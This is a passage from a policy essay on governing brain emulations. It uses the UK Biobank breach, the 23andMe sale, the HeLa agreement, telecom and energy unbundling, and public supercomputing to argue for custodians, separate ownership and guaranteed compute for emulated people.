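Old downloads are a larger problem. About 700 institutions with ended contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data, and about 1,200 projects could lawfully keep theirs for up to another year. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) describes the attempt to recover this data or get assurances that it has been deleted. Other researchers had accidentally posted records online with their code, a problem UK Biobank had to address after a Guardian report in March 2026.

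By 22 May, only 276 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed. Those who stayed may trust UK Biobank, or they may not have thought about it much. Either way, withdrawals are not a reliable check on a custodian's board, and withdrawing does not remove a file that an institution downloaded in 2019 and never deleted.

UK Biobank banned the institutions and closed the platform on 23 April. It also promised faster reports to the board, a dedicated security team, audits of deletion and a check on every outgoing file. Manual checks would take more than 80 staff, so it is buying an automated system, which it expects to finish in 2027. Its chief executive, Collins, had promised the system for around the end of 2026 in *A message to our participants*. The platform was due to start reopening in September, according to Progress Educational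 Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), but was still waiting for government approval on 22 October, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a December briefing on the staged reopening.

### Trusts that bargain for their members

A charity's trustees owe their duty to its purposes, so UK Biobank's trustees may approve a project they think serves health research even if many volunteers would dislike it. A data trust's trustees would instead owe a fiduciary duty to the people the data came from. They would have to act in those people's interests, avoid conflicts of interest and make no unauthorised profit from their position.

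A data trust could also bargain for its members. A company can easily ignore one customer who threatens to delete their data, but it has to listen to a trustee who can make the same threat for a million customers. In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people should be able to choose among many such trusts. One might favour medical research and another strict privacy, and members who disliked how their trust was run could move to another.

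Britain has had a handful of data trust pilots, including one for patients of general practices, but no large data trust is known to operate. English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, so it is unclear what the trustees would hold. European privacy rights belong to individuals, who may not be able to transfer them fully to trustees. Trustees would face legal liability with no obvious source of pay. A new trust would also have too few members to have much bargaining power, which gives people little reason to join.

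Scans would remove some of these obstacles, because a trustee can lock up the drives that hold a template, and a host cannot run the person without it. But choosing among trusts would protect people much less with emulation than with ordinary data, where it would work well. If nine of ten trusts refused to supply a host that mistreats its workers, the host could still fill every job with copies of a single template held by the tenth. Members could leave a bad trustee, but the most permissive trust would set the terms for the whole market. The law would therefore have to set minimum terms for every custodian.

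### The sale of 23andMe

A custodian can also fail financially. The American company 23andMe, which analysed customers' DNA from saliva, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had more than 15 million customers, about 80 per cent of whom had agreed to let their data be used in research, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025) reports that the genetic data of more than 13 million customers was for sale. In June 2025, the company told Congress that about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data since the filing.

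The drug company Regeneron agreed to buy 23andMe for $256 million. TTAM Research Institute then outbid it with $305 million, or about $20 per customer. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up TTAM as a nonprofit in May. Five states objected that the sale would break their genetic privacy laws because, according to MedTech Dive, 23andMe did not plan to ask every customer to opt in. California argued that this had "always been a sale of DNA to a third party" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

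Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June, overruling the states' objections. He called it a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". An appeal court let the sale go ahead, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an account by Paul, Weiss, the company's own lawyers.

The states did not get the consent they wanted, but the buyer, TTAM, promised to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and, as MarketBeat reports, pay for two years of identity monitoring. It also agreed to set up a privacy advisory board and not to pass the data to any later buyer that rejected those policies.

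23andMe's customers did fairly well, but partly by luck. The company had warned them in its privacy policy that it might sell their data in a bankruptcy, and nothing they had signed required the buyer to be a nonprofit.

Creditors would fight much harder over brain scans than over genetic records. A genetic record sold for about $20, while a scan used as a template for copies could have cost billions to make, and its copies might staff a company. 23andMe's customers could delete their data, but deletion would not help a copy that wanted to go on living.

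### The Lacks family and the HeLa genome

Relatives can have a say in access to data they don't own. Doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951 without her knowledge, and laboratories still grow them under the name HeLa. In March 2013, researchers in Germany published the cells' genome without asking her family. The family objected because the genome also contains information about her living descendants, and the researchers withdrew it from public view.

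That August the family reached an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists who want the full genome must apply for it and use it only for biomedical research. A group of six, including two members of the family, reviews each request and advises the NIH director, who decides. Scientists with NIH funding must put any new HeLa genome under the same controls. The family receives acknowledgement in publications but no money.

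The agreement works because scientists want NIH grants, but a laboratory with other funding can buy the cells and sequence them again. A custodian would have more control over access to brain scan data, because destructive scanning leaves no tissue for anyone else to scan.

Relatives have a good claim to be heard about a scan, because it would contain memories of their private lives. But they should not speak for the copies, who, unlike HeLa cells, can give their own opinion. For example, a daughter might want her mother's scan destroyed while the mother's copies want it kept as a backup.

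### Why a scan custodian must control running

Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that the UK Biobank leak shows oversight must continue after researchers get access. A custodian of brain scans would need to go further, because users who ran the scans as emulations would be starting people.

British practice relies on five safeguards: safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), new guidance issued in July, is based on the same five, according to Progress Educational Trust. "Safe data" means that the holder removes whatever identifies the person. Nobody can do that to a template, which contains the person's memories of their own name, home and family, so the other four safeguards have to make up for it.

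Templates are harder to leak than medical records. A table of diagnoses for 500,000 people could fit on a memory stick, so anyone who can disguise it as results can take it. If a custodian capped outgoing files at 100 gigabytes a day, leaking a two-petabyte template through the network would take about 55 years. The danger would come from insiders who physically removed the drives and from hosts that received a template lawfully and kept it.

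The custodian should therefore keep control of a template rather than hand it over the way UK Biobank once did with its data. It could load the template onto a host's machine itself, keep the means of starting further copies, and take back all saved states when the licence ends. Technical methods that split access might enforce this. If the custodian ran the copies on its own computers, it would not have to trust a host, but it would hold most of what a captor needs.

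An emulation custodian would also need a different kind of emergency stop from UK Biobank's. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it ended every analysis in progress, and researchers lost time and money. Closing an emulation platform the same way would end people's lives unless the system saved each copy first. Even if it did, those people would lose about seven months if the closure lasted as long as UK Biobank's.

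It is legally difficult for a trustee to owe duties to emulations, because a trust normally needs beneficiaries who can enforce it and no court recognises an emulation as a person. Most American states already solve this problem for animals by letting an owner leave money in trust for a pet and name a human to enforce the trust. A legislature could let emulations benefit in the same way, and let them enforce the trust themselves once courts recognised them as persons.

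### Minimum terms for a scan custodian

Any custodian would need at least four terms in its founding documents. These terms come from biobanks and trust law, but nobody has tried them for brain scans.

1. No sale on insolvency. The custodian holds templates, and all saved states made from them, on trust. It may not sell them, borrow against them or license them exclusively. Creditors generally cannot take what a bankrupt company holds on trust for others, but legislation should confirm that this covers scans. At roughly $500,000 a year for storage, each template would need an endowment of $12.5 million earning 4 per cent.
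2. A purpose limit. The custodian may release a template only for uses on a published list that the scanned person accepted. "Research in the public interest" is too loose, since almost any employer could claim to serve the public. The list should forbid using copies to guard, audit or govern the custodian. It should also cover imitations. UK Biobank's committee warned that AI models trained on volunteers' records might reproduce them, and a host could likewise train a model on a copy's work in order to imitate the person.
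3. A copy limit for each release. The licence names the host, the number of copies and an end date, for example 20 copies for two years. The custodian then has to find another host for copies that want to continue, or pause them if they agree. Sandberg, in the talk that Gizmodo reported, asked whether an emulation with a life not worth living should be switched off or stored indefinitely. The licence should settle in advance who answers that, and it should not be the host.
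4. A successor named in advance. Another custodian, in a different country and with different funders, agrees at the start to take over and keeps an encrypted duplicate of each template. It needs enough money to run or pause the copies it inherits.

The choice of a successor custodian matters because custody could last for generations. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival. Respondents rated emulation as the revival method most likely to come first. Eight were unsure when a regulator would first approve a preservation procedure, and the most common date range given was 2060 to 2100. A brain preserved today might outlast several custodians. In the 1970s, a Californian cryonics society ran short of money and let the bodies in its vault thaw.

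### Capture of the custodian's own board

Suppose a hosting company becomes a custodian's main donor and, over six years, helps choose five of its nine trustees. The board interprets the terms that bind it, so the trustees don't need to steal anything. The table shows how the board could evade each term.

| Term | What a captured board could do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No sale on insolvency | Grant the donor a 99-year licence instead | Cap the length of licences and publish each one before it starts |
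| Purpose limit | Add security work to the permitted list | Require a court and the scanned people to approve changes |
| Copy limit per release | Approve 50 releases of 20 copies each | Cap the total number of copies running from each scan |
| Named successor | Appoint the donor's subsidiary, then declare insolvency | Let only an outside body replace the successor |

Every remedy depends on someone outside the board. In 2006, UK Biobank's funders set up an Ethics and Governance Council to act as what UK Biobank called an "independent guardian" and to report publicly on whether the project kept to its ethical framework. That council no longer exists. UK Biobank now has an Ethics Advisory Committee, which advises the board.

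The 2026 investigation had a similar weakness. UK Biobank describes the reviewers as three of its own trustees, two outside members of one of its committees and an independent security expert. One of the trustees chaired the committee that oversees access. UK Biobank's general counsel served as secretary and was also one of the seven executives interviewed. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) complained that the report was neither comprehensive nor forensic. The reviewers criticised the executives for informing the board and the volunteers too slowly, and nothing suggests that anyone had captured UK Biobank, but a captured board could clear itself with an inquiry run this way.

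A scan custodian should therefore have a separately funded enforcer whom the board cannot appoint or dismiss. The enforcer would need the same powers over the custodian that an outside protector of copies needs over a host. These include direct access to the computers, which is important because a board can lose control without being outvoted. UK Biobank's full board learned of the listings a week after the warning.

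Dividing the power to appoint trustees would help too. Scanned people and their copies could choose three of nine trustees, a court three and the funders three, with seven votes needed for any release. Anyone trying to capture the custodian would then have to win over trustees from all three groups. Scanned people and their copies should elect their trustees with one vote per scan, not one per copy. Funding for copies already running should continue automatically so that no minority of trustees can cut it off.

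These rules would slow research and make custody more expensive, but that is justified when a release creates people. They would not cover scans that the custodian never receives. A company with its own plant could keep every template it made unless the law required it to deposit them and barred it from running them itself.

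## Separate owners for scanning, hosting and licensing

A law that made scanning companies hand over their templates would be one part of a broader rule. The full rule would bar any company from doing more than one of scanning brains, hosting emulations and licensing templates (holding them and deciding who may run them). The licensor could be a custodian or an ordinary company. Lawyers use the term structural separation for rules that stop one company from owning two linked stages of an industry. Legislators have applied such rules to railways, banks and telephones, so the evidence for them comes from those industries.

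In the earlier example of firm capture, the new owners acquired the plant, the templates and the computers by buying one company. Under separate ownership, they would have had to buy three, and the law would have forbidden the second purchase.

### Why legislators have separated companies

The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), an article about technology companies, that a company has a reason to treat its competitors badly if they depend on something it controls. A scanning company that also ran emulations could scan for its own hosting business first and give other hosts templates with slightly more tracing errors. If those errors made the other hosts' emulations more forgetful, the hosts might never find out why.

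One reason American telephone regulators gave for separation in the early 1970s was that they could not monitor subtle favouritism, because even the injured company might not know about it. Checking who owns a company is much easier than checking how fairly it behaves. Khan accepts that a ban on common ownership has the disadvantage of also stopping companies that would have behaved well.

Khan also finds that legislators wanted to limit power itself. American law kept banks out of most other businesses partly because a company that controlled both credit and essential goods could decide who was able to trade. A company that both held and ran templates could likewise decide who existed as an emulation and what work they did.

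The law would have to define the boundaries carefully. Khan describes how the telephone regulators first tried to separate data processing from communications, found that many services did both, and had to redraw the line. Emulation has a similar problem with saved states, because a host that saves a trained copy has made itself a new template. The law would have to place saved states under the licensor's control as soon as the host makes them. It would also have to specify who may own the neuron model. If the scanning company kept the model secret, it could charge for or refuse every later start of every template, so it should have to license the model to all hosts on the same terms.

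### The break-up of the Bell System

Until 1984 AT&T's Bell System supplied more than 85 per cent of local telephone services in the United States, a similar share of long-distance services and 82 per cent of telephone equipment. Other long-distance companies and equipment makers needed Bell's local lines to reach customers, and complained that Bell refused to connect them. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in 1982 by agreeing to give up its local companies, which became seven independent firms at the start of 1984. These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not make equipment.

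Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that the local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from AT&T's factories in 1982 but only 58 per cent in 1986. They also found that, after the break-up, patenting in the technologies Bell worked on rose by 19 per cent relative to similar technologies where it had not been active (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent). Bell's own patents fell by about a quarter, but the number of important ones did not fall.

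Part of the explanation may be that Bell had held back inventions that threatened its business. Its laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it from the public because they feared people would make fewer calls. An integrated emulation company might similarly hold back a tool that let emulated people move easily to another host.

*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) says that this kind of remedy could help again if competitors are ready to enter the market once the dominant company stops excluding them. In emulation, only hosting would meet that condition, since nobody could quickly build a second scanning plant.

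The Bell break-up, however, came ten years after the lawsuit began, which would be far too slow if emulation arrived suddenly. Legislators would need to pass the rule before anyone built the first plant. The remedy was also temporary. Judge Harold Greene administered the settlement for twelve years, until Congress replaced it with a new law in 1996. Khan describes how waves of mergers then left the industry highly concentrated again.

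### Gas and electricity networks in Europe

European energy companies used to own both the networks and the businesses that sold gas and electricity through them. EU laws adopted in 2009 gave governments two main remedies. They could require full ownership separation, or they could let a company keep its network in a subsidiary that followed detailed rules on its independence. The current rule for full separation of electricity networks, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), bars anyone who controls an electricity producer or supplier from exercising any rights over the network, including voting rights.

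The economic results are mixed. Growitsch and Stronzik's *Ownership Unbundling of Gas Transmission Networks* examines household gas prices in 18 EU countries from 1989 to 2007. It finds that full ownership separation had no effect on prices, while a milder reform, which required separate companies but allowed a common owner, lowered them. *Ownership Unbundling and Investment in Electricity Markets*, which covers 16 European countries from 1998 to 2008, finds that governments face a trade-off between the benefits of competition and the savings a company makes by running several stages together.

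These studies weaken the argument that separation would make emulation cheaper. They provide little evidence about capture, because under the milder reform one owner can still appoint the managers of both companies. That owner could order a scanning subsidiary and a hosting subsidiary to work together, even if their accounts were independent.

If a law let companies choose between full separation and a milder version, many would probably choose the milder one. The European Parliament counted 26 energy network operators, across ten countries, that had stayed inside larger energy groups. According to CEER, the council of European energy regulators, only three operators have moved from that model to full separation since 2018.

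State ownership creates another weakness, because the directive treats two separate public bodies as different owners even if they belong to the same government. Horstmann (2019), in *Implementation of TSO Unbundling Provisions*, reports that in most member states the law divides control of state-owned networks between ministries. This may be enough to stop a ministry from favouring its own power stations. But if one ministry owned the scanning plant and another owned the computers, a prime minister could give orders to both.

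### What three monopolies would charge

Dividing a monopoly into three smaller ones can make customers worse off. The French economist Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 with the example of copper and zinc, both of which a brass maker needs. *On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements* (Amir and Gama, 2025) generalises his result.

Suppose customers want Q = 1 − P emulations, where P is the total price of a scan, a licence and computer time. The units are arbitrary, and for simplicity all three cost nothing to supply.

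A single company that owns all three stages earns P(1 − P). Its profit is highest when P is 1/2, so it sells 1/2 and earns 1/4.

Now suppose three separate monopolies each set their own price. A company that charges p, while the other two together charge y, earns p(1 − p − y). Its best price is p = (1 − y)/2. If all three charge the same, y is 2p, which gives p = 1/4. Customers pay 3/4 in total and buy only 1/4. Each company earns 1/16, so together they earn 3/16. They all charge too much because a company that raises its price keeps the extra money, while all three lose sales.

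Adding a fixed cost per unit at each stage lowers sales in both cases, but the three monopolies still sell half as much as the single one. The table shows what happens if some stages have enough competitors to push their price down to cost, which is zero in the table.

| Ownership of the three stages | Total price | Quantity sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
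| Three separate monopolies | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Two separate monopolies, competition at the third stage | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| One monopoly, competition at the other two stages | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Competition at all three stages | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If one of the three stages remained a monopoly, customers would pay as much as they would to a single integrated monopoly, even with competition at the other two. Lowering prices would require competition at every stage or a regulator that caps the monopoly's prices. The Bell settlement combined separation with a duty to give all long-distance companies access that was equal in type, quality and price. A scanning plant could have a similar duty to publish its prices, take orders in turn and scan to the same accuracy for everyone.

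In *Beware Multi-Monopolies*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says one of the biggest mistakes competition authorities have made is breaking monopolies into several complementary ones. His examples come from Hollywood, where authorities forced film studios to sell their cinemas and a talent agency to separate from a television producer. He adds that competition among a few companies at each stage reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

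The damage may be smaller than the calculation suggests. It assumes that each company announces a price, but companies often negotiate. In a model by the economist Daniel Spulber, separate monopolists who bargain over supply contracts can reach the output that maximises their joint profit. There is also some evidence from American coal transport. *Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads* looks at journeys over two connecting stretches of track and finds that prices were not higher when the stretches had different owners than when one railway owned both.

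Negotiating closely enough to act like a single monopoly on price would be good for emulation prices, but it would also make it easier for the companies to plan a capture together.

By the same calculation, the three monopolies would want to merge because doing so would raise their combined profit by a third. The merger would also cut the price by a third, so a competition authority that looked only at prices would have good reason to approve it. The law should therefore list the concentration of power as a separate reason for keeping them apart, so that lower prices alone cannot justify an exception.

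### More partners to recruit and more companies to obey

Separation makes a secret plan harder because more people have to agree to it. Suppose the managers of any given company have a one in ten chance of joining a plot to run unlicensed copies. If three companies decide independently, the chance that all three would join is one in a thousand.

The protection depends on what the plotters want to do. To scan a new person and run copies of them, they would need all three companies. To run copies of somebody already scanned, they would need only the licensor and a host, so the odds rise to one in a hundred. A host that has already received the template may need no partner, unless a technical lock stops it from starting extra copies. The scanning company could secretly keep a duplicate of each template, but it would still have to find a large computer to run it on.

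Separation also gives each company power over the others. If each company has a one in ten chance of using its position for blackmail, the chance that at least one of three would do so is 27 per cent. The companies could use the emulated people as hostages. For example, a host could threaten to pause 5,000 copies unless the licensor allowed it to make more, or the licensor could threaten to withdraw the host's licences unless it received half the host's income.

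Amir and Gama describe a similar problem that arises when a government buys land from several owners for a public project. An owner who waits until the others have named their prices can demand more, because the project cannot go ahead without the last plot. With emulation, the host would usually be the last to name a price. By then somebody has paid for a scan that nobody can repeat, and the person scanned is dead.

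Three rules would reduce this danger. All three companies should agree on terms before the scan begins. During a dispute, copies that are already running should keep running at the old price until an arbitrator decides. The licensor should have a contract with a second host that has enough spare computers to take over the copies. The third rule is expensive, but without it the licensor cannot credibly refuse the first host's demands.

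### Shares, contracts and shared staff

Companies could comply with a ban on common ownership and still work as one, as American railways and their coal companies did. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, to stop those that owned coal mines from treating other mines unfairly. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it held shares. Justice John Harlan dissented, warning that railways would now defeat the law "by one device or another".

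An investor can control a company with a minority of its shares. Suppose one fund owns 30 per cent of each of the scanning company, the licensor and the largest host. If so few small shareholders vote that only 55 per cent of the votes are cast at each company's meeting, the fund has a majority in all three. A separation law should therefore limit shareholdings that span the three stages to a few per cent, without voting rights, and bar anyone from sitting on more than one of the boards.

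Long contracts can also replace ownership, as they have between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them computers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, examined three partnerships. By its publication, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. None of these deals was a takeover, but between them they gave the cloud companies:

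- shares in the developers and rights to some of their revenue
- in some cases, exclusive or preferential treatment, rights to be consulted and the possibility of influence through board seats
- a promise that the developer would spend much of the investment on the cloud company's own services
- access to the developers' intellectual property, finances and performance data.

The FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers. They also noted that the cloud companies could use what they learned to build competing products. All three companies develop their own AI models, according to an FTC summary.

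Emulation companies could copy these terms almost exactly. A host could invest $10 billion in a licensor, which would promise to spend $8 billion of it on the host's computers and give the host first choice of every new template. The two would remain separate companies, but the licensor would depend too heavily on the host, its main investor and supplier, to refuse its demands.

Competition authorities have mostly studied the AI partnerships rather than changed them. The FTC report made no judgement on whether anyone had broken the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman Pepper Locke, August 2025) called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained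 control of it. When the two companies renegotiated their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The British decision shows why ordinary merger law would protect emulation poorly. A regulator that can act only when one company gains control of another may have to ignore influence that builds up through investments and contracts. A separation law would have to ban exclusive contracts between the stages, limit how long any contract can last and make companies publish the terms. Scanning plants might need an exception for long contracts, because lenders will want guaranteed orders before they finance a plant. The plant could sign these contracts with several licensors instead of one.

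Companies can also coordinate informally. The FTC found that the AI partnerships may let the companies place engineers in each other's offices, where they can learn about each other's technology. Emulation companies could coordinate without exchanging staff, because one clan could supply the computer administrators at all three companies, or at competing hosts, even if the companies had no shareholders in common. Those copies would know one another's loyalties and could guess one another's plans without communicating. A rule about shares and contracts would not prevent this, so a second rule would need to bar any clan from holding sensitive posts at more than one stage.

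### The case for one supervised company

One good argument for leaving everything in one company and supervising it closely is the risk of theft. A template that moves from a plant to a licensor and then to a host is handled by three sets of staff and delivered twice. If each organisation had a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be almost 6 per cent. An integrated company could keep the template on one guarded site.

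Integration also makes it clearer who is responsible. If an emulation wakes up confused, a separate scanning company could blame the host's software and the host could blame the scan. Khan accepts that integration can make products work together more reliably. An inspector would need to learn only one site and question only one management team.

Governments may find these arguments persuasive. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, the US Defense Department and the Reagan administration repeatedly pressed the Justice Department's lawyer to settle the AT&T case, but he refused. A government that relied on one emulation company for secret work would probably defend it in the same way.

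The argument about theft is sound, but the argument about supervision is weaker than it seems. An inspector at an integrated company must rely on that company's records. With separate companies, the inspector can compare the licensor's list of permitted copies with the host's list of running copies, so a cheat would have to falsify both. A regulator can also replace a host that breaks the rules, whereas closing the only integrated company would stop every emulation in the country.

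Supervising behaviour is also slow. In one of Khan's examples, the cable company Comcast promised to group independent news channels fairly as a condition of merging with the broadcaster NBC. Bloomberg complained in 2011 that Comcast had broken the promise, and regulators took more than two years to reach a final decision. A copy running at five times human speed would experience the same delay as more than ten years.

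The best compromise is probably to let one company scan brains and license templates while a separate company hosts the copies, at least while there is only one plant. A template would then move between organisations once instead of twice. The company that held the templates could not lawfully run them, so it would still need a partner to start any copy. Competitors are also most likely to appear in hosting, and if they did, the calculation suggests that customers would pay no more than they would to an integrated monopoly. However, the combined company would earn more from every extra copy it licensed, so it would need the same limits on copying as any other custodian, and an outside enforcer.

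## Public compute for running emulated people

Somebody has to pay for the computer an emulated person runs on, no matter how many companies share the work of scanning, licensing and hosting. Unlike a human who loses a job and a home, an emulation that loses its host stops running and cannot look for another, so it can hardly refuse what the host asks.

Governments could change this by guaranteeing emulations running time, much as they might offer humans public housing or a basic income. An emulation with somewhere else to run could turn down a bad job, report a crime or go on strike.

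Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other party, and the other party is free to withhold it. An emulation is vulnerable to its host in this sense. Chomanski adds that people become less vulnerable when there are more independent suppliers, or when suppliers have less freedom to refuse. Public provision could help in both ways.

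Emulated people could also own the computers they run on. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests this because the hardware is in a sense their body. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems have inalienable ownership of the computing they need to exist. But 20,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each would cost $600 million, and a person who could never sell the chips or use them as collateral would struggle to borrow the money, so most emulations would have to rent. Even those who owned their chips would depend on someone else to run the building and supply the power.

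### A facility, an allowance or a duty on hosts

In the simplest version, a government or public university owns the computers and runs emulated people on them. A public facility can take in someone no private host wants, but its managers decide who gets a place when there isn't room for everyone.

A government could instead give each person a tradeable allowance of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) to spend at any host. Running one person continuously would take 14.6 million chip-hours a month, worth about $29 million today. An allowance in chip-hours covers the same running time even when computing prices rise, and somebody who wants to run for only half the month can sell the rest. But a host that held 1,000 copies against their will could collect 1,000 allowances, so an outsider would have to ask each copy in private where it wanted to spend its hours. A person in debt could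 also sell next year's hours and then have none left to run on, so the law should allow people to sell only hours they have already received.

The third version puts a duty on private hosts. A host could not stop an emulation for non-payment until it had given notice, a court had agreed and another host had taken the person in. British energy regulation works a little like this, since the regulator can appoint a new supplier when one fails. The duty needs no public computers, so it could apply from the first emulation. But a bankrupt host cannot pay for electricity, so each host would have to set money aside before starting anyone. Covering 90 days would take about $86 million per emulation at present prices. Hosts would therefore start fewer emulations, which is reasonable if the alternative is starting people whom nobody can afford to keep running.

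### What public computers could run today

Governments already provide public computing for science and AI, though not for emulations. Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia Grace Hopper chips each (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, 2025). The figures for Leonardo and Arrhenius come from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. The figures for Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The American figure is a rough estimate for the pilot phase of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

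| Machine or programme | Chips | Share of the 20,000 that one emulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 120% |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 | 69% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 27% |
| NAIRR pilot, United States | about 5,000 | 25% |
| Arrhenius, Sweden | 1,528 | 8% |
| Dawn, Britain | 1,024 | 5% |
| CalCompute, California | none yet | 0% |

The table counts every chip as one H100. This overstates Leonardo's capacity, because its chips are a generation older, and slightly understates JUPITER's. Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and JUPITER's chips have 96 gigabytes each, compared with 80 for an H100, according to preliminary figures in *JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025). JUPITER therefore has as much memory as 28,800 H100s. It could run one emulation at the central estimate, two if each needs only 10,000 H100s, and none if each needs 40,000. JUPITER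 ranked fifth among the world's supercomputers in November 2026.

Combining machines at different sites does not help much. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 chips in operation in January and 27,104 on the way, which in theory could run almost three emulations. But the chips running an emulation have to exchange results every tenth of a millisecond. A signal travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so chips in Bologna cannot help run an emulation in Jülich.

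NAIRR, the American programme, mostly coordinates computers that other organisations own. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation set up an operations centre for it. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre. That would pay for running one emulation for about five weeks. CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still only a plan. California Legislature's *CA SB53* created a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would still have to fund the cluster.

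All these programmes grant computing time to temporary projects. EuroHPC's computing time is free to successful applicants from eligible countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Slides from the Czech centre IT4Innovations (2025) list EuroHPC's largest award for industrial AI as 2.4 million chip-hours, which an emulation would use up in five days. Britain's largest standard award in 2026 was 150,000 chip-hours, enough to run an emulation for seven and a half hours, and was only for projects that take place in Britain and aim to benefit it.

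Several governments are expanding:

- EuroHPC has chosen 19 sites for what it calls AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with support for AI developers. It expects the largest to have about 25,000 processors each, enough for one emulation.
- In July 2026 it published EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The European Commission has spoken of about 100,000 chips per gigafactory, enough for five emulations.
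- The University of Cambridge announced a sixfold expansion of its part of the British resource by spring 2026, for £36 million.
- Britain plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030, within a public computing budget of up to £2 billion, according to the minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Twenty times the chips now at Bristol and Cambridge would run six emulations.

Newer chips also have more memory. Each graphics chip in Alice Recoque, an upcoming French supercomputer, will have 432 gigabytes, according to EuroHPC JU. About 3,700 of them would have as much memory as 20,000 H100s.

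### How far the cost would have to fall

The table shows how many emulated people a government could run continuously on $10 billion a year, starting from today's cost of $350 million a year for one emulation.

| Fall in computing costs | One emulation for a year | People supported by $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350 million | 28 |
| 100-fold | $3.5 million | 2,900 |
| 10,000-fold | $35,000 | 290,000 |
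| 100,000-fold | $3,500 | 2.9 million |

If a rich country were willing to pay $20,000 a year for each emulated person, roughly a modest basic income, the cost of running one would have to fall about 17,500-fold. If costs halved every two years, that would take 28 years, until the mid-2050s. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, so the first emulated people might live for several years before the country could afford a general entitlement.

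A government could still support emulated people if there were few of them. After a hundredfold fall in costs, keeping 200 of them running would cost $700 million a year. At that price, no government could afford an entitlement for everyone a host chose to copy.

If a machine could run emulated people at five times human speed, five of them could share it by taking turns, which would cut the cost from $350 million to $70 million per person. Each would run for about four hours a day and experience 20 hours in that time. The machine would spend the remaining four hours of the day swapping people in and out of memory, at about 50 minutes a swap if its storage were as fast as that of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Each person would be absent for 20 hours a day, which would make it hard to keep up a job or a friendship with anyone outside. Running people slowly instead would save little, because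 an emulation's synapses take up the same memory at any speed.

Storage alone costs roughly $500,000 a year. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) give a legal reason for treating storage as the minimum. They distinguish a right to continued existence from the liberty to be running, for AI systems that the law might one day recognise as persons. Pausing a system restricts its liberty but not its existence, as long as its state is preserved. Governments already restrict human liberty through quarantine and pretrial detention, subject to due process. Alexander and Simon also mention a possible right to the energy a system needs, without endorsing it.

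The distinction between pausing and deleting an emulated person is convincing when the pause has a fixed end. An indefinite pause is hard to tell from death, and would let a government silence every emulated critic without deleting anyone. The minimum should therefore be storage plus some regular running time. One week a year would bring the total to about $7 million at present prices, and would give the person time to see a lawyer and look for another host.

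### The state as landlord

Public compute weakens companies' control over emulated people and strengthens the state's. If emulated people can move to a public machine, a company has to offer terms good enough to keep them, although it can still fill its jobs with copies of anyone who accepts bad terms. But if most emulated people run on public machines, an interior ministry could decide who gets to run by rejecting applications for compute, without needing an emergency law.

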